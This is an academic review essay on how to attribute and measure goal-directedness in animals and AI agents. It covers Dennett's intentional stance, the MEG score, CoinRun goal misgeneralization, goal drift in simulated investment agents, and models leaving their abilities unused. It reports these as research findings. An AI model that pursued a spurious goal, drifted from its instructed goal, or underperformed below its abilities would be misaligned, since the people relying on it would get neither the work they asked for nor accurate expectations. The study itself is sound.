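The planner in the simulated maze adapted because it worked out its choice afresh from what it wanted and what it knew. An observer who has the same information can do the same calculation. As an argument, this has three parts:

- A goal-directed policy comes from a calculation that uses a goal and a model of what actions lead to.
- When the environment changes, the agent's model may change, but its goal stays the same.
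- So an observer who knows the goal and what the agent now believes can repeat the calculation and predict the new policy.

For instance, an observer who knows which foods the planning rat prefers, and that it has just seen the doors change places, can predict that it will now go right. If the rat has gone left on every trial for a month, a prediction based on its past choices would be wrong.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argues that to say an agent pursues a goal is to predict what it will do in new circumstances. The essay compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible moves and replies for the best move under the rules, and the other looks up its move in a table. They play every ordinary game identically. If someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the one using the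 table loses to any reasonable opponent. By assuming that a program is trying to win, we can predict how the searching program will play in both games, but how the table program will play only in the ordinary one.

*Two Tales* adds that theorising about a system's goals does not help predict what it will do in a new situation if it cannot adapt its behaviour to its environment. The claim that a goal-directed policy comes from a calculation restates Dickinson's definition in terms of planning. None of these works spells out the inference that links these two points, which is that the agent's flexibility and the observer's success in predicting its behaviour have the same explanation. Predicting behaviour from a goal also assumes that the goal stays the same, and this assumption often fails.

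### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett calls the strategy of predicting a system from its goals the intentional stance. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines it as attributing beliefs, desires and similar states to a system, then predicting what a rational agent with those states would do. Any system that an observer can predict this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

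A chess program is a standard example. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from the currents in its circuits, but a good player often can by looking for the best move on the board. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that whether assuming rationality is useful for predicting the program's moves is a practical question, separate from whether the program really has beliefs. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

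*The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts people's behaviour by charting every physical path they might take. An Earthling who knows what the people want makes the same prediction much more easily, which looks miraculous to the Martian. Dennett attributes the Earthling's success to patterns in human affairs that persist by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". For example, a driver who wants to be home for dinner will probably get there whether or not a road is closed, because she will change her route if it is.

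This is the closest Dennett's passage comes to the parallel with goal-directed control. It also shows that a goal is usually a better guide to where behaviour will end up than to each step along the way. To predict the driver's next turn, an observer needs to know the roads and what the driver believes about them.

### What an observer needs to know besides the goal

Predicting behaviour from a goal also requires knowing the agent's beliefs, which is easy to overlook when those beliefs are true. An observer who knew only the true odds and that the students in Molinero and colleagues' study wanted money would have predicted that they would stop pressing. But the students who continued tended to report in their ratings that pressing still helped, and their behaviour is predictable from that belief and their goal together.

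An observer can abuse this freedom. Some false belief would explain nearly any failed prediction, so an observer who adds beliefs afterwards can almost never be proved wrong. The explanation of the students' pressing is better supported, because their ratings are evidence of their beliefs that doesn't depend on the pressing.

A prediction based on a system's goal can fail until the system learns that its actions have stopped having their usual effects. When Halbout and colleagues gave rats free food, the rats took days to adjust. A prediction that assumed they understood the new arrangement would have been wrong on the first day and right on the tenth, at least for some of the rats.

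Incompetence is harder to allow for. In the maze, a rat that looked only one step ahead went left after the cheese had gone bad, although it knew about the cheese and wanted the carrots more. Given its goal and beliefs, it should have turned right. An observer would have had to know how it calculated to predict the left turn. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a similar example with OpenAI Five, a program that learned a team video game by playing against itself. Knowing that the program is trying to win doesn't help an observer predict where it will fail. Someone who knows how it trained can guess that it has never met certain tricks, such as opponents who stand still to turn invisible, and that it will handle them badly.

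Goals can also change. Outcome devaluation is a change of goal, and an observer who did not know about it would predict the wrong lever. *Two Tales* describes a harder case, an ant with a parasite that makes it climb a blade of grass every night. A grazing animal may then eat the ant, which lets the parasite complete its life cycle. By day the ant looks for food and mates. No single goal predicts the ant's behaviour over a whole day, because some of it helps the ant survive and some of it makes survival less likely. An observer would predict better by treating the ant as having different goals at different hours, or by treating the climbing as a fixed response to nightfall.

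### When past behaviour predicts better

The Q-learner in the maze seems to pursue the best food, and that description predicts its choices perfectly while nothing changes. When the cheese goes bad, a prediction based on this goal is that it will go right, and one based on past behaviour is that it will go left. The Q-learner goes left three times and then right from the fourth trial on. If each prediction gives its favoured door a probability of 0.9, the log-likelihood for past behaviour is 6.6 nats higher after three trials, and the two are equal only after six. When the doors change places, the Q-learner goes left indefinitely, so the goal-based prediction falls further behind on every trial. For an agent with the value-free habit that Miller and colleagues proposed, this happens after either change.

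The same is true of features that serve a purpose but don't change when they stop serving it. A cactus has spines because they deter plant-eating animals, and *Two Tales* accepts that this purpose helps explain them. The cactus still grows spines in a greenhouse where nothing eats it, so a gardener could correctly predict next year's spines from last year's, but not from their purpose.

Past behaviour reliably predicts a habit only while the situation that triggers the habit stays the same. In Bouton's experiments, rats that had kept pressing a lever for spoiled food in their training chamber pressed less for it in an unfamiliar one. An observer could have predicted this drop from what the rats wanted, but not from how they had behaved in the training chamber. Which method works better depends on whether a goal or a habit is controlling the animal's behaviour at the time, and that can change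 with its surroundings.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to calculate whether a system is better described as a device or as an agent. Describing it as a device means specifying which output follows which input, while describing it as an agent means specifying what it is trying to achieve. Every system can be described both ways, so the calculation compares how well each description fits its behaviour.

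They start with three informal examples. Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its curved path, while Newton's laws predict it directly. For a thermostat, "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. It reacts to the position on the board, but describing its reactions takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

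For the calculation, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in the square ahead. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion different devices. An agent headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong step each time. They averaged the probability of the observed path over all the devices, did the same for all the agents, and gave the two groups equal odds at the start. Bayes' rule then gives:

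P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / [P(path | agents) + P(path | devices)]

The table shows which description fitted each path better and by how much.

| Path | Better description | Margin in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | Device | 19 |
| Turning at each wall | Device | At least 17 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 7 |
| Slow route to a balloon, 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 11 |
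| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent | 34 |
| Random moves | Device | 2.5 |

A margin of 7 nats corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1. The slow route still fits an agent because the balloon was hard to reach, and a system that simply reacted to nearby squares was unlikely to reach it. This partly protects against the problem of incompetence, as long as the mistakes look random.

The path that changed balloons halfway directly tests the assumption that goals persist. When Orseau and colleagues allowed only agents that kept one goal throughout, the device description fitted better by about 28 nats. When they allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent description fitted better by 34 nats. Switches must be rare for this result to be informative, because an observer who let the goal change freely at every step could explain any path and so couldn't predict which one the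 system would take.

The calculation uses only what the system has already done. If Orseau and colleagues watched the two noughts-and-crosses programs play ordinary games, they would assign both programs the same probability of being an agent, because the programs make the same moves. That probability measures how well a goal summarises the behaviour so far. To predict how a program would play with the rules reversed, an observer also has to assume that whatever produced the behaviour will respond to the new rules.

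### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds on the same idea from Dennett but gives a score instead of a probability. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the number of nats by which a goal predicts a system's decisions better than guessing does. For a single decision with N options, the formula is:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [ln P(action) − ln(1/N)]

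The average is over the system's actual behaviour. P(action) is the probability of an action predicted from the goal, and it is proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility), as in the rule for exploration in the maze. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely, so the prediction is a guess. Trying every value of β allows an imperfect agent to get a positive score. If there are several decisions, the terms in brackets are added together.

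The name comes from how the formula sets P(action). Among all the policies that earn a given average utility, it uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random. This adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The goal predicts this best when β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because it then also gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese. The calculation is:

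Prediction from the goal = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing = ln 0.5 = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, which lets the goal predict avoidance as accurately as pursuit.

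Multiplying every utility by 10, or adding 5 to each, leaves the measure's score unchanged. The score is always 0 for something the system cannot influence. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more decisions and therefore more evidence.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests MEG in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while staying off a cliff along the top edge, and on 30% of moves the wind pushes it an extra square up. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, -10 for a cliff square and -1 for any other square. In one experiment, MEG for the true reward was 2.4 when the policy ignored the best action on 10% of moves, 0.20 when it did so on 50% and 0.008 when it did so on 90%.

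Another experiment used the best policy throughout but enlarged the goal from one square to four. It measured MEG both for the true reward and for the best-fitting utility function a small neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best fit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy aimed at it. That explains most of the fall in the middle column, but not the small rise at the end. The figures in the right column stay high because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares describes its behaviour more precisely than the true reward does. With one goal square, the best fit found scores lower than the true reward. This can happen because the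 network's search may not find the best utility function, so the method gives only a lower limit.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that the score depends on the measurement conditions. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves differ and they then spend their time in different parts of the environment. The larger problem for prediction is that a score measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

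Suppose the mouse on ice goes right on 80% of trials while right is the better direction, which gives it an MEG of 0.19. The ice then becomes so slippery that the chances of cheese on the left and on the right swap, so the same goal with the same β now predicts left on 80% of trials. If the mouse adapts, predictions from the goal are still 0.19 nats per trial better than guessing. If it keeps going right on 80% of trials, the average log probability of those predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.8 = −1.33, which is 0.64 worse than guessing, while predictions from its past behaviour are still 0.19 better than guessing. The scores from before the ice changed would be the same in both cases.

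A second measurement on the new ice would help only if the analyst noticed a change of sign. The mouse with the habit would still score 0.19, but with a negative β, as if it had started to avoid cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests combining MEG with deliberate changes to the environment, as in Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt. A true goal should keep predicting behaviour after such changes, unlike a spurious one.

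### A wrong goal that fits perfectly

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example of a spurious goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

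The goals "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behaviour on every training level. Anyone who knew what the designers rewarded would naturally have assumed that the system's goal was the coin. More success on those levels would not have exposed the mistake, just as more trials from three steps away would not have shown what the imaginary rat had learned.

Counting coins is a misleading measure of the agent's goal. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59% of the levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. A character running right often runs into the coin anyway. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the small difference, and the agent kept running after it missed a coin.

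Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall that had always been next to the coin in training. They made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so inspecting the critic alone would have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

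In another game, the agent earned rewards only by opening chests, which required keys. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good plan. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key. A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests why such cases are hard to spot beforehand. If a system's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate step, MEG for that step is at least as high as MEG for the target. In training, something the agent wants for its own sake can look exactly like something it needs only as a means.

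More varied training made the coin a better guide to the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins wherever they were. In both cases, the coin was no longer always at the end of the level, so going right earned less reward than going to the coin.

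It is debatable whether the original agent had a goal. "Go right and get past whatever is in the way" could describe a goal or a fixed reaction, just as the thermostat could be described in two ways. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' calculation to a separate, much simpler grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a path that got stuck when the starting point moved had a probability of only 0.07. They accept that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it remains unclear whether the CoinRun agent had a goal.

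### Is there a fact about what a system wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure such as MEG shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. In one example, a mouse is in a grid without cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that desperately wants some is indistinguishable from one that wanders about. In another, the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as aiming for the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

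A defender of MEG can accept these cases. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warns that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse in a grid without cheese gives an observer no evidence about whether it pursues cheese, and the obvious remedy is to add cheese to the grid.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. It might want to eat it now, or to claim it now and eat it later. The possible distinctions are endless, but experiments can settle some of them. Devaluation tests with two foods show that rats are not working for food of any kind. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89%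 of the time, so colour guided it more than shape. An observer needs only the distinctions that affect the predictions being made, though it may be hard to know in advance which ones those are.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other move away from the smell of cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other thinks, and the calculation soon grows too large to carry out. This limits prediction from goals whenever several agents react to one another, even if their goals are clear.

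*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines the goal-directedness of a policy as how likely it is to arise from near-optimal pursuit of some randomly chosen reward, divided by how likely it is to arise from picking actions at random. A classifier estimates this ratio, so if it gives a 0.8 probability to pursuit of a reward, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In small artificial environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy ever chose to stay where it was, which policies that pursue a reward did less often. For large networks, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from internal activity whether the training had given frequent or sparse feedback. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this method assumes sparse feedback is a sign of goals.

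Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used another classifier to predict from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it. But these networks only sorted points into two groups, so they had no outcomes to bring about, and the classifier's input was their parameters instead of their activity. Bush and colleagues could read a network's plans from its activity while it played Sokoban, and changing those plans changed its moves. Rajcic and Søgaard's result is therefore weak evidence against looking inside networks in general.

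Long before these measures existed, the computer scientist John McCarthy offered one reply to the demand for exact definitions. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he objected to requiring a concept such as belief to apply clearly in every conceivable state of the world. He wrote that such concepts are meaningful only in approximate theories. By that standard, "the mouse wants cheese" is useful if it correctly predicts where the mouse will go when someone moves the cheese, even if the concept of wanting doesn't apply clearly in every situation. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as rough tools if people state their assumptions.

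Observers can still agree on a lot, even though the description depends on the observer. Two people may choose different goals to describe the same mouse, but if each writes down the probability of its next move beforehand, they can see from what the mouse does whose prediction was better.

A more practical doubt is whether goals help people predict unfamiliar systems. People are good at predicting one another from goals because they already know what people tend to want and how they pursue it. They have no comparable knowledge of a trained network with a trillion parameters. If they assume it wants what a person would want in its place, they are assuming what they need to find out. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* distinguishes two reasons for describing such a system by a goal. The description may have proved accurate in new situations, or the observer may know too little about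 the system to have a better one. The description deserves much confidence in extreme conditions only in the first case.

*grokking the intentional stance* replies that an observer can require a description of a system to fit its past behaviour and also to hold outside the conditions in which the description was built. A description that passes this test should resemble whatever produces the behaviour. But expecting a description to pass before testing it requires further assumptions about how the system works and what its training tends to produce, and those assumptions need their own evidence.

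Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe systems in realistic simulations than try to identify their goals. This method still predicts from past behaviour, but the behaviour comes from the simulation. It would have revealed the CoinRun agent's failure only if the simulated levels had included coins in unusual places. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people's uses of AI agents keep changing, so a simulation would have to anticipate future uses to stay relevant.

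## Language-model agents in altered tasks

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps, usually through software tools, and receives the result of each step before taking the next. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text, often train it further by rewarding successful answers, and then usually freeze its weights, the numbers set by training. An agent with frozen weights can adapt during a task only through its context, the text it is working from, which includes its instructions and a record of what it has done so far.

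An old way of acting can therefore persist in either the weights or the context. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that researchers can distinguish the two by starting a new conversation. This removes a tendency that came from the context but not one that came from the weights, and there is no equivalent reset for a rat.

### Rotated grids and useless keys

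In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids written as text. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to dense mazes. The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest.

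The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which made a route longer or harder. These changes made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A fixed preference for one direction, like the CoinRun agent's, would probably have shown up here. But the changes, like the repainted sign at the driver's junction, did not alter the effects of actions or the goal. "Up" still moved the model up, and it still had to reach the goal square.

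Other grids had more than one possible goal. In one, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts. But it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its few wasted moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. Its instructions also explained what the key was for, which may have led it to go to the key. Either way, the task isn't a devaluation test, because the model had not first practised fetching the key to open a door that was later removed.

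To test whether the model made wrong moves because it represented the grid inaccurately, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They usually located the model and the goal to within two squares but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so some of the model's mistakes may have been sensible given its inaccurate representation of the grid.

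That evidence is suggestive at best. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Editing the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so they could not show that the model used the map they had decoded. Bush and colleagues had stronger evidence from their Sokoban network, because they could steer it by editing its plan.

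### Abilities that a model leaves unused

An agent may also fail at a task although it has every ability the task needs. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

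In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for a single measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

The researchers test how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only estimates one block's height. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The simulated agent's result is the "full use of abilities" in the formula.

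Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, and two models both build towers of 16 cm. The first measures well enough to reach 17 cm, so its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. The second measures poorly and could reach at most 16 cm, so it scores 1. Only the first model could have done better with the abilities it had. A measure based on the towers alone, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, could not distinguish the two models.

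Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their capabilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once before building its towers.

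Encouragement in the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, but not to the level its measuring ability allowed. In a larger task, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did use their building ability fully. The environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones, and they still built their chosen towers about as well as when building was their only task. These disturbances were isolated, and actions otherwise had their usual effects.

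Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as unwillingness. They inspected the records and found that the models nearly always saw how the parts of a task fitted together, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain the low scores. They accept that the scores could also be low because developers had trained the models to keep their answers short. Such a model would be weighing the tower against another goal, much as an animal weighs food against effort.

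### From profit to emissions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, changed the goal partway through a task. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund whose main goal was to minimise emissions. The instructions told them to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to the main goal and sell their high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters. The researchers scored the ten quarters after it, with 20 runs for each condition.

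The researchers compared each agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the comparison agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested agent put in 60%, the tested agent's drift through action was 0.2. Drift through inaction was how much more of the tested agent's portfolio was still in high-emission stocks at the end, compared with the other agent's.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also drifted more after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted. Its score for action was zero in all 240 runs, and it left a few stocks unsold only in the hardest condition, which combined a long profit phase with messages urging it to keep pursuing profit.

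Longer practice also made Adams's rats slower to stop pressing for food they no longer wanted. But the two results may not have the same cause. The models' weights stayed frozen, so whatever the profit phase changed was in the context, and a fresh conversation would have removed it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also failed in a different way from the rats, which kept doing what they had practised. When nobody was urging it to pursue profit, the model mostly stopped buying high-emission stocks but failed to sell the ones it had. This is close to the reverse of a habit, because the model gave up the practised action and neglected a new one.

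Arike and colleagues tried to find out why longer profit phases were harmful. When they replaced the profit phase with one token (a word or piece of a word) repeated to the same total length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift grew with the number of random replies. However, an agent that simply copied these replies would fail to trade and get the highest drift score, even if it had not kept profit as a goal.

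This suggests that the agents tended to continue whatever pattern their context contained. The closest parallel in animals is the value-free habit described by Miller and colleagues, which strengthens through repetition alone. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. They also advise against using their simulation to compare newer models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

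### Learning new controls

Results for language-model agents go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments in which an agent must discover what its actions do. People can solve all of them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra that September.

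The second figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the shared software it uses to run models from different companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. When an agent's weights are frozen, its performance can depend heavily on what it keeps in its context from earlier attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent learns the effects of unfamiliar actions, but not whether it will abandon a practised action when that action's effects change. An agent that scores well might still repeat an action after it stops having its usual effect.

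### When a familiar method stops working

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that did jobs by typing commands into a computer. For each job, the researchers took a successful solution and changed something it relied on so that it would fail, for example by making a folder read-only. The goal stayed the same and the job was still possible, but nobody told the agents about the change.

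The change was in place before each run began, so the agents had not practised the old method during that run. If they favoured it, that was because they had learned in training how computers usually behave. The table gives success rates on one set of 140 jobs, with five attempts at each version of each job.

| Model | Usual environment | Altered environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
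| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the usual environment but much worse in the altered one, so skill at a task does not reliably predict how well an agent will adapt when the task changes. The drops in performance do not show how often ordinary changes make agents fail, because the researchers chose changes that broke a working solution.

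Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it. This recovered 72% of the lost success on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover and understand the change. The rest remained because the altered jobs were harder even for an agent that knew what had changed.

Models often noticed that something was wrong but did not change their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry what had just failed. They could have been acting out of habit, or they could have mistaken the failure for a temporary fault, which would be a reason to try again. The results also call for caution because a judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled whether models recognised the change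 and revised their strategy, including in GPT-5.5's own runs.

Varied training improved performance in the altered environment. Ordinary further training raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36% to 57% in the usual environment but only from 7% to 11% in the altered one. When half the training jobs were altered versions of the other half, the same amount of training raised it to 60% in the usual environment and 29% in the altered one. Langosco and colleagues had found a similar benefit when they moved the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels.

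### A rule that changes during the task

*AdaExploreBench*, by Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), tests agents on a task whose rule changes partway through. An agent sees a series of cases, from medicine or finance for example, each described by several numbers. It chooses one of four responses, from weak to strong, and a hidden rule determines which is best. The agent can try out invented cases to work out the rule. Then, without warning, one number stops mattering and a different one takes its place, while another number reverses its effect. If a high value used to call for a stronger response, it now calls for a weaker one.

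Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 256 such tasks, using a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol scored 62, and the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 8. The six models that did clearly better than chance before the change lost an average of 27 points in the first batch of cases after it. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

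The first drop is poor evidence of habit, because the agents may not have discovered the change yet. The incomplete recovery is more informative, but the test also limited what the agents could learn from by removing earlier cases and choices from their context, leaving only their scores and the results of the cases they had invented. When Wang and colleagues left the earlier cases in view, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. Making the agents try more invented cases did not help, perhaps because they chose uninformative ones.

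The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule before and after the change. In 36% of the tasks they could compare, an agent gave the same description both times. In 18% of tasks, agents identified the replaced number but missed the reversal, while in 4% they identified the reversal but missed the replaced number. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents find it harder to revise what they believe about a familiar factor than to notice a new one. The scoring may account for part of this difference, since an agent got credit for a reversal only if it gave the correct direction both before and after the change.

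*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a grid puzzle in which the rules can change during play, observations are unreliable, and information carries a charge. This combination is closer to ordinary working conditions, but it means a low score could have several causes.

### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

None of these experiments lowers the value of an outcome that an agent has learned to produce and then records the agent's first choice without feedback. The switch from profit to emissions comes closest, but the instructions included it in advance, and the agents kept receiving results afterwards. The following design is a proposal based on the experiments with rats.

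Researchers would train copies of a model to use two tools, "scan", which produces amber tokens, and "sort", which produces blue ones. Each token would earn 10 points. Some copies would train for 200 rounds with each tool and others for 20,000, and the researchers would then freeze the weights. Each copy would then exchange free tokens at a counter, with no tools available. Half the copies would find that amber tokens now earn nothing, and the other half would find that blue tokens now earn nothing.

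Each copy would choose one tool, with the record of these exchanges still in its context, and receive no tokens. A goal-directed copy whose amber tokens had become worthless should choose "sort". A copy that relied on stored values or repetition would favour neither tool, because its training had treated both alike. Researchers can run as many copies as they like, so they could use only each copy's first choice, whereas doing the same with rats would require a great many animals.

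The researchers would ask separate copies which tool produces amber tokens and which colour is worth having. If these copies answered correctly while the tested copies still chose "scan" half the time, the tested copies would probably be failing to use what they knew, as Everitt and colleagues' models did. The researchers could also compare copies that write out their reasoning before choosing with copies that must answer immediately. Requiring an immediate answer would serve the same purpose as the short deadlines in experiments on people.

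Unlike a rat, a language model may have read about these experiments. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out that the machine was continuing familiar text. To check for effects of training, they propose a "told copy" of the model, which reads a description of the training without going through it. If told copies ignored the tokens' new value as much as copies with 20,000 rounds of practice, researchers could not attribute the behavior to the practice.

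A contingency test could use the same tools while both colours kept their value. Suppose each use of a tool costs 1 point and has a 50% chance of producing a token. Either tool is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points a round, and waiting is worth nothing. The agent next reads a log of rounds played by another copy, in which amber tokens also arrive in half of the rounds without a scan. The new values are:

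Scan = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

Wait = 0.5 × 10 = 5

Sort = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 9

A planner should now choose "sort", even though "scan" works as well as before. Comparison copies would read a log with the same number of scans and amber tokens, but every token would follow a scan. The two groups would differ only in whether the tokens depended on scanning, and neither would have practised under the new arrangement.

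In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) used a control of this kind during training. Pairs of copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had already learned to give a particular two-part answer, which carried a small penalty. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for that answer. Its partner received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The copies whose rewards depended on the answer gave it in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and their partners gave it in 634.

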